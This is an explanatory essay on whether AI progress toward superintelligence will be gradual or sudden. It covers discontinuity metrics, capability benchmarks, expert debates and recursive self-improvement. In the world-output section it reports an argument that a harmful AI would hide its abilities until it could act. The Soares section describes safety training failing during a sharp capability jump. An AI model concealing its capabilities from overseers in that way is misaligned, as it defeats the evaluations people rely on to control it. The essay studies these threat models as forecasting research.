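# Continuous versus discontinuous progress toward superhuman AI

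## What would count as a sudden jump in AI capability, and what as smooth progress?

Artificial intelligence already beats people at some tasks, such as chess, and many researchers expect it to eventually outperform them at nearly all intellectual work, which would make it superhuman in the broad sense. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about when takeoff will come and, separately, about whether it will be continuous. Those who expect continuity think capability will stay close to trends visible beforehand, whether slow or fast. Those who expect discontinuity think at least one decisive advance will go far beyond what earlier trends implied.

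Much of the argument is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. In the best-known version of the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People on both sides accept that something like this could happen. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) points out that a slightly less capable machine would come before Good's machine and would already be helping with AI research.

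In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated on a blog how suddenly AI would advance. Hanson expected change over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought the rise to vast superintelligence might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. In 2018 *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argued that progress would be gradual because someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one. The same year, Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump and found none convincing. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2021 in blog posts and chat logs, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later condensed. Christiano, by then the leading gradualist, still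 gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

How people should prepare depends on which view is right. If takeoff is gradual, developers can test AIs slightly below human level and governments can see the change coming. If it is sudden, there may be little warning, and safety methods have to work the first time. A sudden jump could also give one developer a lead that nobody else can close. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability across the board) says that such a decisive advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Barnett is less sure of the link. He notes that Western European nations with rifles conquered peoples without them, although rifles improved only a little each decade.

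### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict, and expresses its size as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In AI the measure is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that gives different systems comparable scores. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by 10 points a year and a new release raises it by 50, the discontinuity is equal to five years of progress at the earlier rate.

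The full calculation also subtracts the time since the previous record, so a field that stalls for a century and then catches up with its old trend overnight has no discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. By the same rule, the 50-point release counts as a four-year jump if it arrives a year after the previous record.

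In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it. These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than software. A 2007 gain in computer chess equaled a little over five years of earlier progress, so AI Impacts does not list it as substantial. A three-year jump at the frontier, meaning the best performance reached by any AI system at a given date, would be dramatic for everyone in the industry but fall far below the ten-year threshold.

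Every such figure also depends on the trend the analyst fits to the earlier points. The SS Great Eastern, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if the size of the largest ships is assumed to have grown exponentially, by a constant percentage a year. The ship was 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth is assumed to have been hyperbolic, with the percentage itself rising over time.

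AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero, because the first unit of anything would count as infinitely many years of progress. Even if the first AGI were such a case, the group argues, anything important enough to transform the economy should also cause a visible jump in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

### Jumps, slopes and speed

AI Impacts counts level jumps, which are single advances that put a measure well above its trend line. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen with or without a level jump. Both are trend breaks. Speed is a separate property, because a trend can be steep from the start and never break. The invented scores below show the difference.

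| Year | Slow and steady | Level jump in year 3 | Slope change after year 2 | Fast and steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 130 |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 160 |

The fast and steady column ends far above the others, yet anyone who had seen its first three entries could have predicted the rest.

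In the historical record jumps and slope changes often come together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the rate of improvement went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that set the airspeed record in 1956, was 19 years early, and annual gains in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Land speed records come closer to a slope change alone. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the pace went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but if one treats all the records as a single linear trend, no car was more than ten years ahead of it. (Splitting the records into several trends does produce some modest jumps.)

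When a new record appears, nobody can tell whether it is a jump or a change in slope. In the third year of the table, both show up as one point above the line, and only later entries reveal whether the old rate has returned. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and starts a new, faster one after two in a row. Disputes about a single impressive AI release are often about this distinction, and they tend to stay open until the next few releases are out.

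Older terms for AI takeoff didn't clearly separate speed from continuity. According to AI Impacts' summary of his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. "Slow" then became the usual name for the gradual position, which is misleading because gradual progress can be fast. Barnett gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making AI, which produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead of the rest.

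The same can hold for takeoff as a whole. The researcher Tom Davidson, in a model that Astral Codex Ten compares to skiing down the face of Mount Everest, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. The forecast contains no sudden jump. Recursive self-improvement can also be smooth in this sense. AI Impacts observes that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though the difference might mean very little to people living through a fast enough loop.

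### The same progress on two scales

Whether a curve looks smooth depends partly on the scale of its axis. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 512 after nine years and 1,024 after ten. On an ordinary axis, the line looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply, because the tenth year adds as much as the total accumulated by the end of the ninth. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the same numbers form a straight line.

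Whether the tenth year counts as a jump depends on the trend the analyst expected. Someone who expected linear growth would compare that year's gain with the average over the first nine years, about 57 a year, and conclude that nine years of progress had happened in one, a jump of eight years. There would be no jump for someone who expected doubling. AI Impacts leans toward exponential trends in ambiguous cases, which makes it less likely to mistake ordinary compounding for a discontinuity.

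Yudkowsky objects to smooth historical curves because progress can look gradual in retrospect, once someone has found the right thing to plot, and still have been abrupt by the measures people cared about at the time. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about an improvement on some benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of progress is the same.

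### World output as a test

Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano predicts an intermediate stage in which AI is merely very powerful but economic growth is already far outside modern experience.

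Yudkowsky objects that economic output may stay on its ordinary trend until AI causes a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of his argument, regulators can keep useful systems such as self-driving cars off the market for years, but an AI would not need their approval to cause a catastrophe. An AI that meant harm would also have reason to appear weaker than it was until it could act. In either case, people could not foresee the catastrophe from growth figures, even if the underlying technology had improved smoothly.

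Another weakness of Christiano's test is that it measures speed as well as continuity. A fast enough exponential fails it without any jump, even if regulators and deception play no part. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not, and notes that AI may barely affect total output until it is nearly transformative. Suppose people produce a constant 100 units a year while AI's output grows tenfold every year, from 0.125 to 1.25, then 12.5, then 125. Total output goes from about 100 to 101, then 112.5, then 225. It doubles in the final year with no four-year doubling before it, although AI's growth rate never changed. If AI's output only triples each year, and the rest of the economy grows a little, a four-year doubling narrowly precedes the one-year doubling.

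### How the two main capability measures work

Most recent claims about trends in AI rely on two measures that do not involve the economy. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI systems. It combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark does. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100 percent, and scores typically rise from one level to the other quickly.

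*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 percent, and one a unit below scores 27 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can receive comparable capability numbers without having taken the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

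Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The zero point and units are therefore arbitrary, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

The second measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals completing most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a financial program by writing code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. AI models attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve for each model of success against the logarithm of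 human time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon does not measure how long a model works alone. The success rate is also an average, and the odds on a particular task can be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. In the original study, horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent.

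Both measures leave out a lot. The ECI is a single number, so a model that excels in one specialty may rank low. Developers can also train toward popular benchmarks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, whereas most long projects involve other people and unclear goals. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies saw in their own work.

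METR has begun to fill the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of their designs useful.

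The two measures can also give opposite impressions of the same events. When the ECI was launched, 5 points on it corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in the index appear as explosive growth in hours. Gregory Lewis gives an example in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That update added more minutes than all previous AI progress, but it was only about 1.3 doublings. Lewis concludes that capability has no true scale, and that the ECI's even spacing is a product of the S-curve its makers assumed. Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and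 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Lewis's objection weakens any claim about the true shape of progress, but it matters less for whether a given measure has departed from its own earlier trend. The main obstacle to judging that is noise, which affects estimates of level jumps far more than estimates of slopes. METR puts the usual error in a model's time horizon at a factor of two in each direction, and its range for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months in the original study, so at that rate a factor of two is about seven months of progress. A release that seems half a year ahead of the trend may be exactly on it, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because their estimates share many of the same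 errors.

Slopes are more reliable, since they are estimated from many models over a wide range. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. For the ECI, Epoch AI tested its method on simulated data and could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Those simulations had a single clean break in the trend, and a gradual acceleration would be harder to date.

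## Is general intelligence a single discovery still to be made?

Some people who expect discontinuity think that general intelligence depends on a single discovery still to be made. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* calls this the search for a "secret sauce". They argue that general problem-solving has a compact core, a method that works on nearly any subject and is simple enough for one team to find, and that a system with only most of the method is of little use. Whoever completes the method would therefore gain many abilities at once, and AI would go from unimpressive to extremely capable with little in between.

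The argument depends mostly on the claim about incomplete versions. If a half-finished method worked half as well, progress would be gradual however simple the method was. Yudkowsky defended the claim in a 2021 debate with Christiano over *Takeoff speeds*, using examples from other fields. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights, he wrote, need not have 95 percent of the ability of an AI with all 20. None of the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes was an airplane that flew at a fifth of the speed, and Bitcoin had no forerunner with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano thinks such cases are uncommon. Past applications of AI, which he considers the closest analogies to AGI, have depended relatively little on key insights.

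### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence is biological. He credits chimpanzees with at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech", yet they have nothing like 10 percent of the human effect on the world. They cannot drive a car even badly, or get part of the way to the Moon. Evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the resulting brain could also do nuclear physics. Since natural selection works by adding a small number of genes, Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can open up a huge range of new subjects. If such changes are possible in brains, AI developers could come across one too.

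Christiano replies that selection tends to produce steady change in the traits it selects for, while other traits can change very quickly. Evolution did not select for usefulness, and on this view chimpanzees are nearly useless as engineers because they were never selected for engineering. Since AI developers do select for usefulness, they will look for generality from the start if it is valuable, and accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. Generality should therefore appear early and in a weak form.

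Christiano applies the same reasoning to "universality", the ability to keep learning on one's own, given enough time, up to any level of capability. He expects developers to reach universality while their systems are still much weaker than people in other ways. He therefore disagrees with picturing a weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks until the AI suddenly becomes universal. In 2018 he suspected that developers could already build a universal AI, and had not done so because it would be very slow and no more useful than the systems they had.

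Suppose someone thinks, before considering chimpanzees, that there is a 50 percent chance that evolution's different aims would be enough to produce a gap as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano also argues that this person should expect such a gap at least half the time even if intelligence is an ordinary technology, so seeing it can at most double the odds that intelligence is special. Odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) could rise no higher than 1 to 2 (33 percent). Yudkowsky answers that theories devised to explain away a few awkward facts often deserve a low initial probability. If that probability were 5 percent instead of 50, the same evidence could multiply the odds by as much as 20.

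Yudkowsky's broader reply is that Christiano gives a reason for AI to follow a different curve from evolution's but doesn't say what the new curve looks like. He calls this an argument from ignorance, because it infers that progress will be smooth from the fact that the circumstances differ. He finds it very plausible that the first universal AI will be weaker than a person. But developers might then give it 100 times as much computing power, and it might start with skills that early humans lacked, such as programming and exact arithmetic. Christiano's reply doesn't guarantee that years would pass between a weak universal AI and a dangerous one.

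Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's reply leaves the shape of the curve open. But the comparison with chimpanzees shows only that a small change can have a large payoff. A sudden jump also requires that nobody makes the change until late. Evolution could easily have produced it late because it was not selecting for general problem-solving, but AI developers would have to miss it while looking for it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) criticizes Christiano's reply, yet reports only a slight shift in its author's view toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

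Humans' lead over chimpanzees may also owe less to individual brains than the comparison implies. AI Impacts suggests that people may have gained their advantage as groups, through innovations such as language that let them share what they learn. If so, part of the gap comes from accumulated culture, and an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that culture.

### The "one algorithm" argument

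A more general version of the argument doesn't depend on chimpanzees. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in a few steps, perhaps only one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence is like this. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly. The mental moves a person needs to play the board game Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, may even be the algorithm already, in which case the main remaining task is gathering enough hardware.

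AI Impacts considers the argument weak. People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity alone does not make one likely. The group knows of no strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than all those inventions. To change its mind, it would want such a reason and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause discontinuities.

AI Impacts is also unconvinced by the argument that AI will leap ahead because ability rises steeply with brain size. If adding hardware were such a cheap way to gain ability, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI came close to human level.

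Much of this assessment rests on how rarely any technology advances in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky objected, in remarks recorded in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, that it is hard to tell which of these arguments are about how intelligence works and which merely place AI in a reference class and require strong proof that it is different. The low base rate is a good reason to start out skeptical, but it cannot settle whether intelligence is an exception.

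### The sharp left turn

The same post quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the word "discontinuity" misrepresented his position. He thought AIs able to rewrite themselves would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but he did not see that as the central disagreement. It mattered more to him that people would build AIs in many different ways, and that some new designs would improve very steeply as they first came online. Google's search engine, for example, improved very quickly between not working and working a little. Katja Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she had always meant a new system doing much better than the previous one.

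In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a team trains an AI that generalizes so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI probably won't need explicit training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that developers push far enough tends toward general competence. He sees nothing comparable pulling its goals toward the ones its developers intended, so he expects safety training that worked on weaker versions to fail just as the system's abilities increase sharply.

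Soares argues that the change does not require recursive self-improvement, since people outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He also cites human evolution as evidence that the change will be sharp. Using machines, humans can fly far faster and higher than any other animal, and carry far heavier cargo.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that AI training differs too much from evolution for the comparison to work. Developers use small models to tune the training process and then put most of their computing power into one large run, rather than spreading it over millions of tiny, slightly different models. People gained enormously once culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. AI developers could in principle do something similar by reusing the computation they spent on older models, but even perfect reuse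 would add little because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one.

Soares's prediction is hard to test before it comes true. He warned that good behavior from weaker models would not reassure him, and conceded that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn. He did not say which thresholds, only that he hoped to recognize them, so progress since 2022 is hard to count as evidence for or against his prediction.

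### A brain-like successor to language models

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text that people have written. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks they will never reach superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a different, brain-like method, probably within 5 to 25 years, and superintelligence to follow almost at once. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance see large language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

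Byrnes starts from the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm running in about 100 million similar units. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and the same design has produced farming, science and rockets without modification. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered. This argument is stronger than the comparison with chimpanzees because it doesn't depend on how evolution arrived at the brain or what it was selecting for.

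Byrnes expects a sudden jump because an AI built with the new, brain-like method could not become useful early by imitating human writing, as language models did. It would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would lie in getting it to do anything that language models cannot. After that, he guesses, superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of further research, over at most about two years. He also guesses that training an AI to human level might need only a gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022, but he does not defend the hardware guess in the essay.

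One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unresolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that its proof might be short and elegant but hard to find.

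A commenter on the essay accepts that a new method may come but expects weaker versions of it first. Early versions would need far more computing power. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would have used a large cluster to train an AI that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, or have it rely more on imitating human work than brains do. Language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but they still took many years to develop.

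The two sides also disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes says that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to strongly superhuman takes very little. The reply estimates that the second stage would need 30 to 300 times as much computation, and notes that chess and Go programs in general took many years to move through the human range.

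Byrnes argues that every forecast of gradual progress needs something to slow the new method down after it becomes impressive and before it becomes superintelligent, and he cannot see what that would be. The critic suggests that inefficiency could slow it. A first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take years of research or many more chips. That bottleneck is plausible, though Byrnes's main reply to such proposals is that the core is too simple to need much further work. The brain is proof that a better method exists, but much weaker evidence of how quickly people could perfect one.

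### Language models as a test

In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had a "weirdly shallow" kind of generality. It could handle a wide variety of text but wasn't as deeply general as a chimpanzee. He wrote that there might be an intermediate step between such systems and people, but that nobody had seen it. Language models can now finish software tasks that take professionals hours, and most of them still begin by learning to predict text.

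On one reading, scaling up a simple method made further insight unnecessary. Generality arrived in a weak form, people found uses for it, and it improved as developers added data and computing power. Christiano predicted something close to this, and it counts against the claim that incomplete versions of general intelligence are of little use.

Another reading is that the discovery was already made in 2017, when a team at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. Yudkowsky offers the transformer as an example of a key insight, and some evidence supports him. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small models one at a time and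 could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold. Together these explain a gain of less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

According to MIT FutureTech's own summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as computing power grows. The transformer is one example, since its advantage over the design it replaced is greater in larger models. Much of the progress may therefore come from a few ideas, but their benefits arrived gradually as developers bought more chips. Discovering a simple principle behind intelligence need not cause an immediate jump in AI capability.

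Byrnes doubts that the same would hold for a brain-like method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he discusses estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. To the extent that language models have improved through a long series of refinements, he attributes this to their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, which he thinks a brain-like AI would not need.

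He also holds a third reading, that the deeper insight is still missing. In 2025 his example was that no AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. In the discussion of Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he wrote that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. He admitted that he finds it hard to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models will not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, but they could advance a very long way without disproving that.

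### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The strongest new evidence comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

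Earlier in the year OpenAI had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. It used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and spent less than $2,000 on each problem. Willison (2026) points out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

These results show that language models can do original work at the frontier of a difficult field, so such work does not require a brain-like successor. In 2025 Byrnes expected these models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, but that now looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

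It is less clear how much credit the models deserve. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other discoveries involved less guidance. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic result on the Riemann hypothesis that began when a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. METR cautions that generic prompts can hide the expertise people put into choosing problems, training the model and verifying its answers.

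Byrnes had already compared that year's earlier results with AlphaZero, which in 72 hours of training surpassed what chess and Go players had learned over centuries. He argued that language models absorb what people already know and then add a little. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a statement about points in a plane, mathematicians could understand the solution with concepts they already had.

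One commenter objected that human mathematicians also mostly rearrange familiar ideas. Byrnes answered that this is true only of small steps. He said that over some 200 years, mathematicians went from having no number theory to the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting distant parts of mathematics. He sees no sign that language models can build a new body of concepts on that scale.

The Riemann proof is harder to fit into this debate because nobody has yet absorbed it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. Those pages could contain new concepts or just an enormous amount of ordinary reasoning. A short proof of the kind Byrnes imagined may also exist. Mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI because a program can check every step, whereas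 someone founding a company gets no such feedback. If language models do lack something essential, that lack may matter more in work without such checks.

The proofs also make a level jump harder for any new method to achieve, because a jump has to beat the existing trend, and language models have raised that trend a long way. A brain-like AI that did mathematics as well as a professional would have been an astonishing leap in 2021 but would not be one now. Byrnes's scenario would produce a jump only if the new method far surpassed both people and the best language models. He expects it to, and compares the result to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.

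## Can steady improvement cross a point where AI progress feeds itself?

Byrnes expects a jump because he thinks someone will discover a new method. A jump could also happen without such a discovery if recursive self-improvement is strong enough. If each gain leads to less than one further gain of the same size, the effect dies away and human researchers still set the pace. If it leads to more than one, progress can keep accelerating without any increase in human effort. A small improvement that takes AI past that point could matter far more than an equal improvement a year earlier.

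### The nuclear pile

The usual illustration is the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and a single neutron and all its descendants add up on average to 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k). That total is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At k = 1.001 the total has no limit, and the number of neutrons in each generation grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations.

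Yudkowsky told the story of the reactor in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), during his debate with Hanson. On December 2, 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team were testing a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Control rods limited the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Each time the team pulled the last rod a little further out, the neutron count rose and then leveled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered it out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. The factor k had reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes. It rose about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before Fermi shut the pile down, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

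Yudkowsky's lesson is that anyone who assumed 57 layers of the pile would behave much like 56 would have been disastrously wrong. But the example also helps people who expect continuity. Output rises tenfold between k = 0.9 and 0.99, and tenfold again by 0.999, so an observer would see steep increases well before the threshold. Just past the threshold, very little happens at first. Suppose one fresh neutron enters the pile every generation. The number of neutrons in the latest generation would then be:

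| Generations elapsed | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

After 100 generations the two piles differ by only about 10 percent. The huge difference takes thousands of generations to appear, so how sudden it looks depends on how long a generation lasts. At k = 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,150 generations, so a generation in Fermi's pile averaged about a tenth of a second. It was that long only because a small fraction of neutrons emerge late, as the products of fission decay. If k had been about 0.65 percent higher, the reaction would have sustained itself without the late neutrons and grown much too fast to control.

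### What multiplies in AI research

In AI research, k is the number of further improvements that an average improvement makes possible by making AI better at research. Yudkowsky called the analogy with a nuclear chain reaction inexact, because neutrons split one atom after another in the same way, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. He still thought it made sense to ask what a self-improving AI's average multiplication factor would be. Another difference is that Fermi controlled k by moving a rod, whereas k in AI research would rise as AI took over more of the research and fall as the easy ideas ran out.

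One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought Hanson was more like Fermi, since Hanson was the one making predictions from established theory. Fermi knew in advance where his pile's threshold was. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well, and treats this as a reason for alarm. Fermi's pile shows that steady increases can cross a threshold, but not that AI research is near one.

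Economists have since tried to define the threshold in measurable terms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses as its measure how much faster algorithms improve when they become 1 percent more efficient. If they improve more than 1 percent faster, the acceleration sustains itself. The paper describes estimating this percentage, and extrapolating when it might cross 1, as arguably the most important empirical task in judging whether such an acceleration will occur.

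A generation in AI research is one cycle in which a better AI helps make the next improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that generations differ enormously in length. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to produce results, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

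These differences largely determine whether anyone could react. At k = 1.001 a doubling takes about 690 generations, which is 12 minutes if a generation lasts a second, almost two years if it lasts a day, and about 350 years if it lasts six months. With six-month generations, k could pass 1 without anyone noticing, but a doubling would take between three and four years at k = 1.1 and only six months at k = 2. The time people have to react therefore depends on both the length of a generation and how quickly k keeps rising after it passes 1.

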